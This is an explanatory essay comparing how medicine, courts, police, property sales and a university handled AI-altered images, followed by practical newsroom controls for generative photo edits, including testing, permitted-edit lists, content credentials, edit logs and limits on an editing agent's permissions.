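Ignorance of the rules is a weak defence for an author who has agreed to be accountable. But a retraction is a heavy penalty, and one commenter on Retraction Watch's article thought an honest mistake should be corrected by publishing the unmodified photograph. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, generally supports that approach. In its guidelines, it suggests a correction when a small part of an otherwise reliable article is misleading, especially through honest error, and it describes retraction as a way to correct the literature rather than to punish anyone.

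The case for retraction is that the photograph was nearly the whole article. Another commenter asked how anyone could trust the rest of the picture when AI had altered the scale, and people on social media doubted that the casts were genuine. The authors said they had sent NEJM the raw images, but they declined to send the original to reporters, according to Futurism's *Not Following the Rulers*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the software had altered the casts.

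NEJM could have retracted the article and published a corrected version in its place, which the ICMJE allows when the error was honest. If the raw photograph showed the same casts beside a crooked ruler, doctors would have kept a rare and useful picture, and the record would still have shown what went wrong. Replacing the article seems the better outcome, provided that somebody at the journal had first compared the raw and published pictures.

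The journal's part got less attention. Its editors had accepted a picture with an impossible ruler, which a reader caught. A British newspaper would have to answer for such an error itself. NEJM removed the item, but the explanation came from the authors, in a notice written in their voice.

### Proving that an image is reliable in court

A judge has to decide whether jurors should see an image at all, while a journal can publish first and retract later. Judge Leroy McCullough of King County, Washington, faced that decision in March 2024 in *State v. Puloka*. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder over a 2021 shooting, and a bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone. The original video, which was blurry and low-resolution, was already in evidence, as Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains,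 but the defence also wanted to show jurors a clearer version. The defence's expert had made it with Topaz Video AI, which sharpens and enlarges video, and Adobe Premiere Pro, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*.

Washington's courts use the Frye test, named after a 1923 case. A party offering evidence from a new scientific method must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports that film-makers use Topaz widely, but the judge held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. The choice makes sense, because a film-maker wants a convincing picture, while an analyst has to know which details the camera recorded.

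Judge McCullough excluded the AI-enhanced video, writing that the tool used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", a phrase Gizmodo quoted with approval. He also feared a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about how the model worked, according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

The party offering a video in court has to prove that it is reliable, so the court could exclude this one without finding anybody at fault, even if the expert had been entirely honest. The defence carried the same burden as the prosecution would have, although a defendant in a murder trial doesn't otherwise have to prove innocence. In a newsroom, the burden usually falls on the person who disputes the image. Nine aired its graphic without having to prove anything, and Georgie Purcell had to find the original photograph to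 show that it was false.

Excluding the video did the defence little harm, since jurors could still watch the original. The decision would have been harder if the original had been lost. The ruling comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reported that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the decision but expected courts to accept similar tools as the technology improves. Lawyers have long shown jurors brightened or slowed-down recordings, and a sharpening tool that marked every pixel it had estimated might one day be acceptable too.

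Federal courts apply a different test under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling an expert must show that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and that the expert reliably applied reliable methods. Because the rule covers expert witnesses, it is less clear that anyone has to meet the same standard when a lawyer offers a program's output without one.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to those rules, proposed Rule 707 (printed in Law360) to close this gap. When a witness's testimony on the same point would fall under Rule 702, a court could admit machine-generated evidence without an expert only if the evidence met Rule 702's requirements. The output of "basic scientific instruments" would be exempt. Stone stresses in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* that whoever offers the output would bear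 the burden.

Rule 707 would not have changed the result in *Puloka*, because the case was in a state court and the defence had an expert. It would matter more if, say, a party in a federal case offered an image of a number plate sharpened by ChatGPT and called no witness who could explain how the software arrived at the characters.

The proposal has stalled. The committee heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, called the rule overly broad. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In June 2026 the Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committee, sent the rule back for revision and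 further study, along with the separate problem of deepfakes, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026). The advisory committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn. Until a new rule takes effect, federal judges have to work with the existing ones.

### A badge on a drugs photograph

A picture that never reaches a courtroom doesn't have to pass any of these tests, even if it shows evidence. Police in Westbrook, Maine, searched a home on Brackett Street on 24 June 2025 and seized drugs that they said included methamphetamine and fentanyl. Reed reported in *Police department apologizes for sharing AI-altered photo of seized drugs* that they posted a photograph of the haul on Facebook the following Sunday evening. The photograph showed bags of white powder on a countertop beside a scale and a spoon.

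Womack reports in *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media* that an officer had asked ChatGPT to add the police badge to the photo. ChatGPT added the badge but also distorted the packaging and removed some of the items. The Maine Wire (2025) published the unaltered photograph, which showed that the edit had turned readable text on the packets into gibberish.

When people complained, the department denied using AI. It later deleted both the photograph and the denial, according to The Daily Dot's *Maine police department caught using AI to doctor "drug bust" photo*. Unlike Nine, the department then named the wrong program. It apologised on 1 July and blamed "a Photoshop app", and only afterwards told a local television station that the tool was ChatGPT, as the Miami Herald's *Police apologize after using AI-altered photo to boast about Maine drug bust* reported.

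"None of us caught it or realized it," the department wrote in a statement quoted in Police Magazine's *Maine Agency Apologizes for Using AI to Edit Evidence Photo*. It also conceded that it should have investigated the picture further once people raised concerns. The second failure is more serious. An officer who asks an AI to add a badge may well not expect it to change the drugs, but the department had the original, and anyone there who had compared the two pictures before issuing the denial would have found the gibberish within seconds.

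The police department apologized as a whole and blamed automation, which was broadly accurate. Its chief then announced plans to stop posting photographs of evidence and to revise the social media policy, according to *What the AI-altered banner should teach us* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper. These changes will prevent a repeat, but so would the smaller change of adding the badge with an ordinary editing program, which can lay it over a photograph without altering the rest of the image.

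The picture was publicity, and a prosecutor would presumably rely on the drugs themselves and the unaltered photographs. But people who see a Facebook post may later serve on a jury, and if a department had publicly denied altering a picture of evidence that it had altered, a defence lawyer could reasonably ask what else it had failed to check.

### Homes for sale in California

*What you should know about California's new listing photo law* (2026), from the property trade site Inman, describes nearly 20 years of gradual enhancement of listing photos. Estate agents started with small improvements, then used AI tools to remove utility poles, add grass and furnish whole empty homes. Some listing services, the shared databases through which agents advertise homes, already required agents to disclose virtual furniture.

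Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 723 has required disclosure when a digitally altered image is used to advertise a property for sale. According to the California Department of Real Estate's *Real Estate-Related 2025 End-of-Year Chaptered Bill Summaries*, a licensed agent or broker, or anyone acting on their behalf, must say on or next to the image that it has been altered and provide a link or QR code to the original. The Real Deal's *AB 723 takes effect cracking down on fake listing photos* (2026) reported that the law also covers photography firms and listing services. The regulator's summary puts the duty on licensees and people acting for them, which would include a photographer hired by an agent but less obviously a listing service.

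The duty applies to edits that add, remove or change elements of the picture. According to the Beverly Hills Courier (2025), it doesn't cover cropping or adjustments to lighting, exposure, colour or angle if they leave the representation of the property the same. Photo agencies draw a similar line between correcting and inventing, but a news agency would reject the invented version, whereas a Californian agent can publish it with a notice.

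The law applies whatever the agent intended. Suppose an agent asks a program for a sunnier garden and it also removes a power line. The picture needs a notice because part of the view is missing, but an agent who hasn't compared the two versions may think that only the light has changed and publish it without one. The link to the original helps only once somebody has recognised that the picture needs it. When the agent does provide the link, the person with the strongest reason to compare the pictures carefully can do so, which neither Nine's viewers nor NEJM's readers could.

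California Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, who introduced the bill, argued that undisclosed alterations mislead people into spending time and money on homes that don't look like their pictures, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. An agent whose pictures materially misrepresent a home can face claims from buyers and action under the state's licensing laws. But the notice doesn't have to say what changed, and a buyer may never follow the link. A wide lens can also make a small room look larger in an unaltered photograph.

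Most buyers visit a home before committing to it, but renters often don't. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave this as a reason for a further bill, AB 2025, to extend the same duty to rental listings. The original law therefore started with the customers more likely to discover an edit themselves.

### A student replaced on a banner

In September 2026 a friend sent Billy Ramirez, a student at Stanford University, a photograph of him and two other students at a Lunar New Year dinner in 2024, along with a banner made from it. On the banner, an AI-generated Black woman stood in Ramirez's place and the other two students looked thinner. *Stanford R&DE Uses AI to Race Swap Students for Advertising* (Molloy, 2026) broke the story on 21 September in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. Ramirez said that he had found the banner hilarious at first, but that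 being left out made him feel "silenced and erased".

Two days later the university confirmed that its housing and dining department had altered the picture with generative AI. The Stanford Daily article *University confirms use of AI-edited photo amid controversy* (Xu, 2026) reports that the department had also put the students in Stanford merchandise. A spokeswoman said that Stanford's policy strictly prohibits using AI to produce or alter images of its people and events, and that failing to disclose the change was a second breach. The university took the banners down and promised more training for all staff and a proper review of materials.

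This was one of the clearest rules in any of these fields and stricter than most press codes, but it didn't stop the banner. KQED's *Stanford AI Usage, 'Face Swaps' on Campus Banner Sparks National Backlash* (2026) noted that the university had already used the photograph unaltered, so the department had a true picture available. Nine could say that it had started from a cropped copy, but nothing similar is known to have forced the edit at Stanford.

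Nobody has publicly established what the operator asked for. Molloy treats the change as evidence of the university's racial preferences, but reports no instruction to change anyone's race. The merchandise seems to have been requested, because software is unlikely to add one university's clothes unprompted. The slimmer faces could be the kind of unrequested change that researchers have measured in editing tools. Replacing a man with a woman of another race is far more drastic than the typical change in those studies, so a deliberate request is more plausible, though not proven.

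Gupta, writing a month after the banner came to light, compares the two possibilities with earlier cases. At Westbrook the tool went beyond the request. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2000, staff inserted a student of colour into a crowd on the cover of an admissions booklet. Wisconsin apologised to the student and reprinted the whole run. Gupta points out that the remedy depends on which case Stanford's resembles, since training helps people who misunderstood a tool but does little about people who knowingly broke a rule. Stanford announced the training before it had told anyone which kind of case it was dealing with. An investigation was under way on 1 October, but three weeks later reporters still hadn't established who had requested or approved the edit.

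The students have little legal protection. Zachary Henderson, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, told ABC News' *Students outraged after Stanford University uses AI to alter race* (2026) that Ramirez probably has no recourse, while the other two could ask what they had agreed to and whether the depiction had harmed them. The software changed Ramirez the most, but he has the weakest claim because the finished banner no longer shows him. The other two later reported embarrassment and harassment, according to Gupta.

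Tulane University's *AI Usage Principles* (2026) require communications staff to have a person review and approve anything AI has edited, and to record the tools they used and who approved the final version. Tulane allows more than Stanford does, but its records would make it easier to find out who had approved an edited image.

### Which differences have a reason

The table compares the five fields. For the police and for Stanford, it gives what the organisation did or announced, because neither case went before an outside body.

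| Field and case | Who signs for the image | Must anyone keep the original? | Must anyone disclose the change? | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical publishing (NEJM) | The named authors | Yes, as research data | Yes, to the journal at submission | Correction or retraction |
| Courts (*Puloka*) | The party offering it, usually through an expert | Generally yes, as the best evidence | Yes, and the party must prove the method reliable | The judge excludes the image |
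| Police publicity (Westbrook) | The department | Yes for the case file; no known rule for publicity | No known rule at the time | Apology and a new policy |
| Property sales (AB 723) | The licensed agent or broker | Yes, where buyers can see it | Yes, on or beside the image | Licence action and claims from buyers |
| University publicity (Stanford) | The university; the approver is unknown | No rule announced | Yes, but disclosure doesn't make the edit permissible | Banner removed, staff training |

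Some of this follows from what the pictures are for. Jurors may send someone to prison because of a detail in a video, and they can't easily forget that detail if it turns out to be invented, so it makes sense for the party offering the video to prove first that the video is reliable. A picture of an empty flat with digital furniture shows what the flat could look like, and a buyer who knows the furniture isn't real loses nothing. Other doctors may consult a clinical photograph for years, so a journal has good reason to mark any correction to it permanently.

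Who signs depends more on history than on what the image is for. Medical authors put their names on their work because their careers depend on published papers, and estate agents are identifiable because the state licenses them. Publicity offices have usually issued pictures in the institution's name, so when a false one appears, people outside the office may not be able to tell whose decision it was. A banner's purpose explains why it carries no signature, but not why the public still can't find out whether anyone approved it.

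Access to the original image is also an accident. A Californian looking at a kitchen in a property listing has a right to see the unedited photograph, but a doctor looking at a patient's airways in a journal doesn't, although the details may matter more to the doctor. A journal could publish the original online beside the edited version at almost no cost. Privacy is sometimes a good reason to show the original only to an editor or a court, but it can't have been the reason at Westbrook, where the photograph showed packets on a countertop.

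The oddest difference is in how ignorance is treated. The NEJM authors lost their article although they said they hadn't known the policy, while Westbrook's officers said they hadn't known what the tool would do and received no reported penalty. Altering a photograph of drug evidence is at least as serious as straightening a crooked ruler in an image. But the authors had accepted a duty to answer for their work before they published it, and the officer with the Facebook account apparently had not.

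No toolmaker answers for the image in any of the five rows, though the EU's Article 50 now requires toolmakers to mark what their systems generate. Courts, journals and licensing boards regulate the people who appear before them, not software companies. Yet in both the ruler and drug packet cases, software used to make a small change rewrote text it had no reason to alter.

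## What oversight an organisation needs before it delegates image edits

A written rule didn't stop Stanford's banner, and such rules do little unless staff know about them and somebody checks their work against them. Many newsrooms have no such rule. In the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a late-2024 survey of 1,004 journalists, 60 per cent said their outlet had guidelines on at least one AI issue. Only 44 per cent had guidelines on human oversight, and 32 per cent said their outlet offered AI training. In *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*, Mayhew (2026) reported on a newer survey of 448 people in 86 countries, mostly editors and executives, which found that 61 per cent of newsrooms offered no formal training in new skills.

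Rules about pictures are rarer. RMIT University's *Australian media need generative AI policies to help navigate misinformation and disinformation* describes a study in which T.J. Thomson and two colleagues interviewed 20 photo editors and people in similar jobs at 16 media organisations. Little more than a third of the organisations had an AI policy for images. The sample is small, and the share has probably risen since the interviews a few years ago. Thomson also found many policies "general and abstract", and thought clearer ones could prevent incidents like the Purcell graphic. CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, reports in *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* that policies rarely cover how to choose and buy tools.

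*The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) cites an analysis of guidelines in 17 countries that found almost all of them require human supervision. Research on automation bias suggests that supervision alone is a weak safeguard, so an organisation also needs other controls, starting before anyone opens an image.

### Testing the tool on the desk's own pictures

Poynter's fill-in policy for newsrooms, McBride, Mahadevan and Elkins's *Template for a basic newsroom generative AI policy* (2024), has product teams test software for reliability and accuracy before using it on anything the audience will see. At Reuters, an AI governance committee chaired by the editor-in-chief meets monthly to test tools against the agency's standards before approving them, and it can always shut one off, according to CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026).

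A picture desk can test generative expand well by using photographs it already has in full. Staff take 50 full-length photographs of people from the archive, half of them women, and crop each at the chest. They extend the cropped copies with the prompt box empty, then compare the results with the originals. At five minutes a picture, this takes about four hours, and the desk should repeat it whenever the toolmaker changes the model.

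Testing 50 pictures is a compromise that works much better for ruling a tool out than for approving it. If the tool makes a serious error in one picture out of ten, the test will almost certainly reveal it. If the rate is one in 50, the test has only a 64 per cent chance of showing any errors. A desk that finds none can't conclude that the tool is safe, because the true error rate could still be as high as 6 per cent.

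Testing generative expand before use would probably have led a newsroom to rule it out for news portraits in 2024. When Crikey tried it on photographs of only six politicians, the results included briefs and bare midriffs. A newsroom that had seen those results could not have called the Purcell picture a surprise.

Larger customers can ask the supplier to share the work of testing. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* reports that Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, negotiated regular automated tests with the company that built its chatbot and also runs its own tests every two weeks.

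### Switching generative features off

The next control is to disable generative functions on any computer that handles news photographs. This prevents an operator who only wants to resize a picture from accidentally generating part of it. With the function off, making Nine's canvas taller would have left an empty strip at the bottom, and somebody would have had to decide what to do about it.

A software update can bring back an editing function or add a new one. In their template, McBride and colleagues therefore ask both the newsroom's AI team and its visual journalists to watch photo-editing programs for updates. Somebody has to have this job, since a policy that names specific functions won't cover ones added later.

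The main drawback of this oversight is lost time. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, reports that graphics teams save hours each day with Photoshop's generative tools. Thomson warns that an outright ban would put a newsroom at a disadvantage and be almost impossible to enforce. An operator can always upload a photograph to ChatGPT, as the officer in Westbrook did.

Both objections are weaker if the desk disables generative tools only for pictures of real people and events, and keeps them for illustrations that nobody would mistake for photographs. Somebody determined can still get around the rule, but they can't then call the result an accident. The evidence for this control is indirect, because no study seems to have compared desks with and without it, but it doesn't rely on a tired person to notice a problem.

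### A list of permitted edits

World Press Photo, which runs the world's largest photojournalism contest, has written a list of rules that a newsroom could adapt. The table summarises the 2026 rules from its *What counts as manipulation* and *2026 Contest Judging Procedures*.

| Edit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Cropping out unimportant details at the edge | Allowed |
| Removing sensor dust, or scratches on a scanned negative | Allowed |
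| Noise reduction and automatic colour or contrast | Allowed within limits that the organisers and jury set |
| Using AI to select an object for a local adjustment | Allowed within the same limits |
| Enlarging with an AI tool such as Adobe Super Resolution or Topaz Photo AI | Banned, because the tool adds information |
| Generative fill | Banned |
| Copying material at the border to make a neat crop possible | Banned |
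| Removing marks from a person's body | Banned |
| Phone pictures in HDR, portrait or panorama mode | Banned |

The ban on copying border material is the rule closest to Nine's case. Photographers were extending the edges of pictures by hand long before generative expand, and the contest treats that as adding content even if the filler is only more sky. The organisers have kept the ban on generative fill for 2027, according to World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions*.

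Dewis, in *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph*, objects that a fair amount of ordinary, honest photography breaks these rules. A stitched panorama of a flooded valley can be accurate, as can a phone picture in HDR mode, which combines several exposures to keep detail in bright and dark areas. A newsroom could reasonably allow both. It has less reason to relax the bans on generated content, which has no basis in what the camera recorded.

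The rule on noise reduction is too vague for a newsroom. A jury can decide whether a finished edit went too far, but an operator needs to know the limit before starting, so the desk should choose a maximum setting and write it down.

Newsrooms need specific rules as well as general principles. Every newsroom already had a principle of accuracy in January 2024, but a graphics worker couldn't have learned from it that one option in the crop tool adds invented content. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, told CJR that rules go out of date quickly while principles last, and doubted that anyone ever looked at Zetland's policy. Klitgaard has a point about lists of approved programs. The Wall Street Journal aims to revise its guidelines every six months or after a big change in technology. More frequent revisions can cause confusion, since research cited in *The GenAI Catch-22*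 found that constant changes leave journalists unsure what they may do.

Organisations also need to be careful about exceptions to their rules. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) rules out AI changes to how real people and events look, except for changes that are "clearly labeled and editorially justified". FAVS News' *AI policy* uses the same template without the exception. The FAVS version is better for a busy desk because nobody has to decide on deadline what counts as justified.

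### Checking the picture against the original

World Press Photo checks whether photographers have followed its list. Entrants whose pictures reach the later rounds must supply the file as the camera recorded it, according to *Verification process*. This can be a raw file, which holds the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor. If the photographer has only a JPEG, the organisers ask for at least seven frames, including three from before the picture and three from after it. Entrants who can't supply the files can't win. Asking for a sequence makes cheating harder because a forger would have to alter all the frames consistently.

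World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?* sets out the comparison, which analysts carry out in ordinary Photoshop:

1. They load the original and the entry as separate layers, then resize and align them.
2. They switch back and forth between the layers to see what changes.
3. They use blending modes, which combine two layers by a formula. The "difference" mode subtracts one layer from the other, so identical areas turn black and altered ones show up.
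4. They compare the histograms, charts of how many pixels are dark or light, to see whether heavy darkening or lightening has hidden anything.
5. They examine the picture at 100 per cent, where each pixel of the photograph fills one pixel of the screen.

The contest's results are the best available evidence that this works. In 2018 photographers entered 73,044 pictures, and analysts checked 159 entries from the later rounds. They excluded 20 for altered content and four for excessive processing, about 15 per cent of those checked, according to the World Press Photo Foundation's *Technical Report 2018 Photo Contest* (2018). The photographers had mostly removed very small things, and experienced jurors had let those pictures through. The report gives no estimate of how many alterations the analysts missed.

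The entrants had also agreed to the rules and knew that the organisers would ask for their files. Some of the excluded pictures reproduced, almost exactly, the forbidden edits shown in the contest's guidance video. According to World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters*, the organisers had required original files since 2014, but the exclusions continued. iMediaEthics' *World Press Photo Entries* (2015) reports that 8 per cent of late-round entries were excluded in 2014 and 22 per cent in 2015, and TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest* (2016) gives 16 per cent of 174 finalists for 2016. The rules changed between contests, so these figures don't show a trend, but they show that publishing a list isn't enough.

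The contest limits the work by checking only pictures that might win. A newsroom can likewise check only the edited pictures it means to publish. If each comparison takes two minutes, a desk that edits 200 pictures a day would need six hours and 40 minutes, or most of one person's shift. A desk that edits ten would need 20 minutes.

Staff need the original for the comparison, so they have to save the picture as it arrived, under a name that nobody will overwrite. For a news portrait, they should also look for the fullest available version. The file Nine started from, for example, was already cropped.

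### One operator, one approver and a reason

The template by McBride and colleagues includes a form for recording which journalists will be responsible for an AI project and which editors will oversee it. A picture desk needs to do the same for each edit, naming one person responsible for it and one who must compare it with the original before approving it. Naming both stops each from assuming that the other has checked. It also makes them accountable for accuracy, the kind of accountability that reduced errors in the flight experiments of 2000.

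The approver needs time to check edits, and news organisations are often short of it. Annika Ruoranen, a former head of responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, told the Reuters Institute that middle managers were already overloaded with daily work when she had to ask them to take on AI governance too. The Indian news site Scroll responded to reviewer fatigue by limiting how much AI-assisted output its staff have to check. A picture desk could set a similar limit, and delay or drop any edits beyond it.

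The operator should also give a reason for any content that wasn't in the original. "To fit the format" explains why the desk wanted a taller picture, but not why viewers should see clothes that nobody photographed. The guidance for visual teams that Poynter (2025) added to its kit puts accuracy above aesthetics, so layout is never a good enough reason to add something to a news photograph. The operator can put the cropped picture on a plain background instead, though the graphic will look a little worse.

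### How content credentials work

Content credentials, the signed editing records that the C2PA standard defines, can start in the camera. When a photographer takes a picture, a camera that supports the standard writes statements, called assertions, about the device and the picture. According to C2PA, these include a thumbnail and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one pixel changes.

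The camera lists the assertions in a document called a claim, signs the claim with a secret key, and embeds the whole record in the picture. Anyone with checking software can recalculate the hash and verify the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, nobody has changed the picture or the record since the camera signed them.

When an operator opens the file in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a new record listing the edits, calculates a new hash and signs again. The earlier record stays inside the new one, so a reader can trace the picture back to the camera. The publisher can add its own signature at the end.

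The signature on an image's provenance record usually belongs to a device, a program or an organisation. According to C2PA, the program signs on behalf of whoever holds the signing certificate, who may not be the person editing the image. Naming a person takes an extra signed statement, described in Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, that ties a named individual or organisation to particular assertions in the record.

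Much of the practical value depends on what happens to the file next.

| What happens to the picture | What happens to the record |
|---|---|
| An operator crops it in a program that supports credentials | The record survives, with the crop added |
| An operator crops it in a program that doesn't | The record disappears, or no longer matches the picture |
| Somebody takes a screenshot | The new file has no record |
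| A website strips hidden data when somebody uploads it | The record disappears from the file |
| A broadcaster puts it on television | Viewers normally can't see the record |

A watermark or a fingerprint can sometimes repair the damage. A fingerprint is a code calculated from the picture's general appearance, so it survives moderate changes that would break a hash, as imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* explains. Software can use it to find a copy of the record, if somebody stored one. Japanese television broadcasters can't yet carry credentials in their signal, according to 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, an article on the Japanese technology site ITmedia.

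A missing record proves nothing, because most genuine pictures don't have one and anybody can remove it. A picture with a valid record can still be false, since a camera can sign a photograph of a fake shown on a computer screen. Sony's system tries to prevent this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional.

### Who uses credentials in 2026

Camera makers have made the most visible progress this year. Apple announced in September that the iPhone 18 Pro can sign photo data at the moment of capture, a feature it calls Reference Image. Gregory (2026), who had campaigned for such features for more than a decade, welcomed it in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* but thought it left questions unanswered. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony now sells licences for its verification service to individual photographers.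 Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) covers only still pictures, and recording edits requires compatible software.

Software for the steps between capture and publication is improving. The Norwegian company Fotoware added credentials to its picture archives in September, with support from capture to publication, according to blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026). If an archive drops the record, the next editor has no history of the image. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* reports that a conformance programme now sets requirements for how signing tools handle their keys and what they may sign automatically.

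Newsrooms are further behind. The public broadcaster France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening bulletins every day since September 2025, and IPTC, the standards body for news media, calls it the first news provider to sign its daily output routinely. Viewers can check the signed videos on a dedicated page of its website. IPTC also keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has verified, but its *Media Provenance* stresses that being on the list doesn't guarantee that what they publish is true. Nine could therefore have put a valid signature on the Purcell graphic.

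### What an internal log adds

Suppose the graphic had carried a full set of credentials. The record could have listed an enlarged canvas and content from a trained model. It would not have explained why nobody looked for a fuller photograph, or what the approver compared the graphic with. An edit log can, and it costs about a minute for each picture. For Nine's graphic, the entry might have read:

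| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Photograph from the web, already cropped at the chest |
| Tool and version | Photoshop, generative expand |
| Prompt | None |
| Options | Three, second one chosen |
| Reason for added content | To fit the graphic's format |
| Compared with | Nothing |
| Operator and approver | Two names |

These details are invented, except for those in Nine's account. The most useful line is "Compared with", because an operator who would otherwise have to write "Nothing" may look for something to compare the edit with.

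The log also has to include the image files. McBride and colleagues want an editor to review prompts and everything to be replicable, but an operator who uses generative expand may not type a prompt, and running it again produces different clothes. The desk should therefore save the starting copy and all the options, including those the operator rejected.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 250,000 articles, and software classed about 9 per cent of the recent ones as partly or wholly AI-generated. It suggested that reporters, too, log their use of AI so that their newspaper can disclose it accurately. No study seems to have measured whether logs prevent false pictures. Logs are mainly useful after an error, when the organisation has to find out what happened and people's memories are unreliable.

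### After a false picture has run

The organisation should correct the picture where people saw it, and just as prominently. If the graphic ran on the evening news, the correction should run there too, with the original photograph on screen, because a note on a website reaches different people.

A good correction is specific. When iMediaEthics got the contest's figures wrong in 2015, it added a dated note giving the correct statement, "not twenty percent of all entries as originally stated", and said it regretted the error. Readers knew exactly which claim to discard. An apology for an altered picture also has to explain who decided what. Here is a bad one:

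> Automation in our editing software produced an image that was not consistent with the original. We apologise for any offence.

The software is the only actor in the first sentence, and viewers don't learn what was false. If Nine's account is right, a better version might have been:

> On Monday we showed Georgie Purcell in clothes she was not wearing. Our graphics desk extended a cropped photograph with a tool that generates the missing part. A producer approved the graphic without comparing it with a full photograph. This is the original. We have switched the tool off for news pictures and apologised to Ms Purcell.

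The better version identifies people by their jobs, which is enough for the public, and a reporter could check every sentence. But it admits a lapse that lawyers might prefer to leave vague, and the experiments on blame suggest that audiences punish human mistakes more than technical ones. Disclosing the use of AI can also reduce trust. Trusting News' *Building trust with AI* reports that some people trusted the news less after learning that a newsroom had used AI, even when the notice included details they had said they wanted. The case for the fuller apology is that Purcell and the viewers are owed an explanation, whether or not it benefits the organisation.

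The organisation should also send the toolmaker the starting copy, the settings and the result. This takes a few minutes if the log exists. One report may achieve nothing, but the toolmaker can't find a pattern of errors across its customers if none of them report any.

Any penalty should depend on what the person could have done differently. World Press Photo automatically excludes entries with added or removed content, while its jury discusses cases of excessive processing. In 2018 it barred two photographers for five years after a second exclusion. Such strict penalties are fair in a contest where entrants choose their own pictures and have months to prepare them. An untrained graphics worker told by a manager to use the tool has much less control.

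### Nine's graphic, step by step

The table applies each control to the Purcell graphic, assuming that Nine's account is accurate.

| Control | What would have happened | Would it have stopped the graphic? |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the desk's own portraits | Staff would probably have seen women in revealing clothes | Probably, if a manager had acted on the result |
| Generative features off | The extra space would have stayed empty | Yes, unless the operator switched them on |
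| List of permitted edits | The list would have ruled out adding content at the edge | Yes, if the operator knew the list and followed it |
| Keeping the original | The desk would have kept a cropped copy | No, unless staff also had to find the fullest version |
| Comparison by an approver | Everything below the crop would have shown up as new | Yes, if the approver rejected added content |
| Reason for added content | The operator would have written that the format required it | Yes, if layout didn't count as a reason |
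| Credentials and log | The organisation would have had a record of the edit | Not directly |
| Good apology | Viewers would have learned what happened | No |

Disabling the function was the easiest control and depended least on anyone's attention. The comparison would have been a strong second safeguard, but only alongside the list, because without a rule against generated content, an approver could have seen that the lower half was new, thought it looked fine, and approved it.

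### When the desk is small

A local paper with one person handling pictures can't employ a second to approve them, and it is unlikely to buy archive software or signing licences. Such papers may also rely on AI more than others do, since the audit of American newspapers found particularly high rates of AI-generated text at smaller local ones.

The most effective controls on the list take little effort, however. Changing the settings takes minutes, and saving the original takes seconds. Kelly McBride of Poynter said a small group of journalists needs a couple of hours to fill in the kit, before managers approve it. A desk could write a rule for pictures in one sentence, as FAVS News did.

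A small desk can't afford to check generated content properly, so it should publish less of it. If nobody else is available to compare the versions, the operator shouldn't add anything to a news photograph. A large desk with a trained approver can allow more. The cost of checking is a reason for small organisations to delegate fewer edits, not to skip the checks.

### When an agent makes the edits

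All these controls assume that one person starts each edit and another looks at the result, which is not the case when a software agent makes many edits in a row. Agents are still uncommon in newsrooms. In the survey that Mayhew reported, 10 per cent of respondents used them for transcription and translation, the most common use. But a picture agency could soon ask an agent to prepare a day's photographs for 20 customers who need different formats.

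Suppose an agent makes 2,000 edits a day. Comparing each with its original for two minutes would take 67 hours, or more than eight full shifts, which would probably cancel the saving from delegating the work. Checking a random sample of 100 takes a little over three hours. If 20 of the 2,000 edits are wrong, the sample will contain one of them on average and none on about 36 per cent of days, so about 19 wrong edits will go out on an average day.

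Sampling can show that an agent has a fault, but it can't protect each person whose picture the agent edits wrongly. Kasper Lindskow, who heads AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, told the Reuters Institute that newsrooms increasingly need people to look for patterns across the whole output, as well as at single cases. For example, a reviewer who puts 500 edited portraits side by side may see that the agent is smoothing women's skin.

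That protection has to come from limiting what the agent can do. An operator may forget the list of permitted edits, but the organisation can build it into an agent's permissions, so that the agent can crop, resize and adjust colour but can't call a generative function. Any job that needs added content goes to a person, who can refuse it or make the edit under the normal rules. If the editing program also records in the file's credentials that a trained model supplied part of a picture, the publishing system can read the record and hold the file automatically. This works only if every program in the chain writes accurate records, so the system should also hold files that arrive without one.

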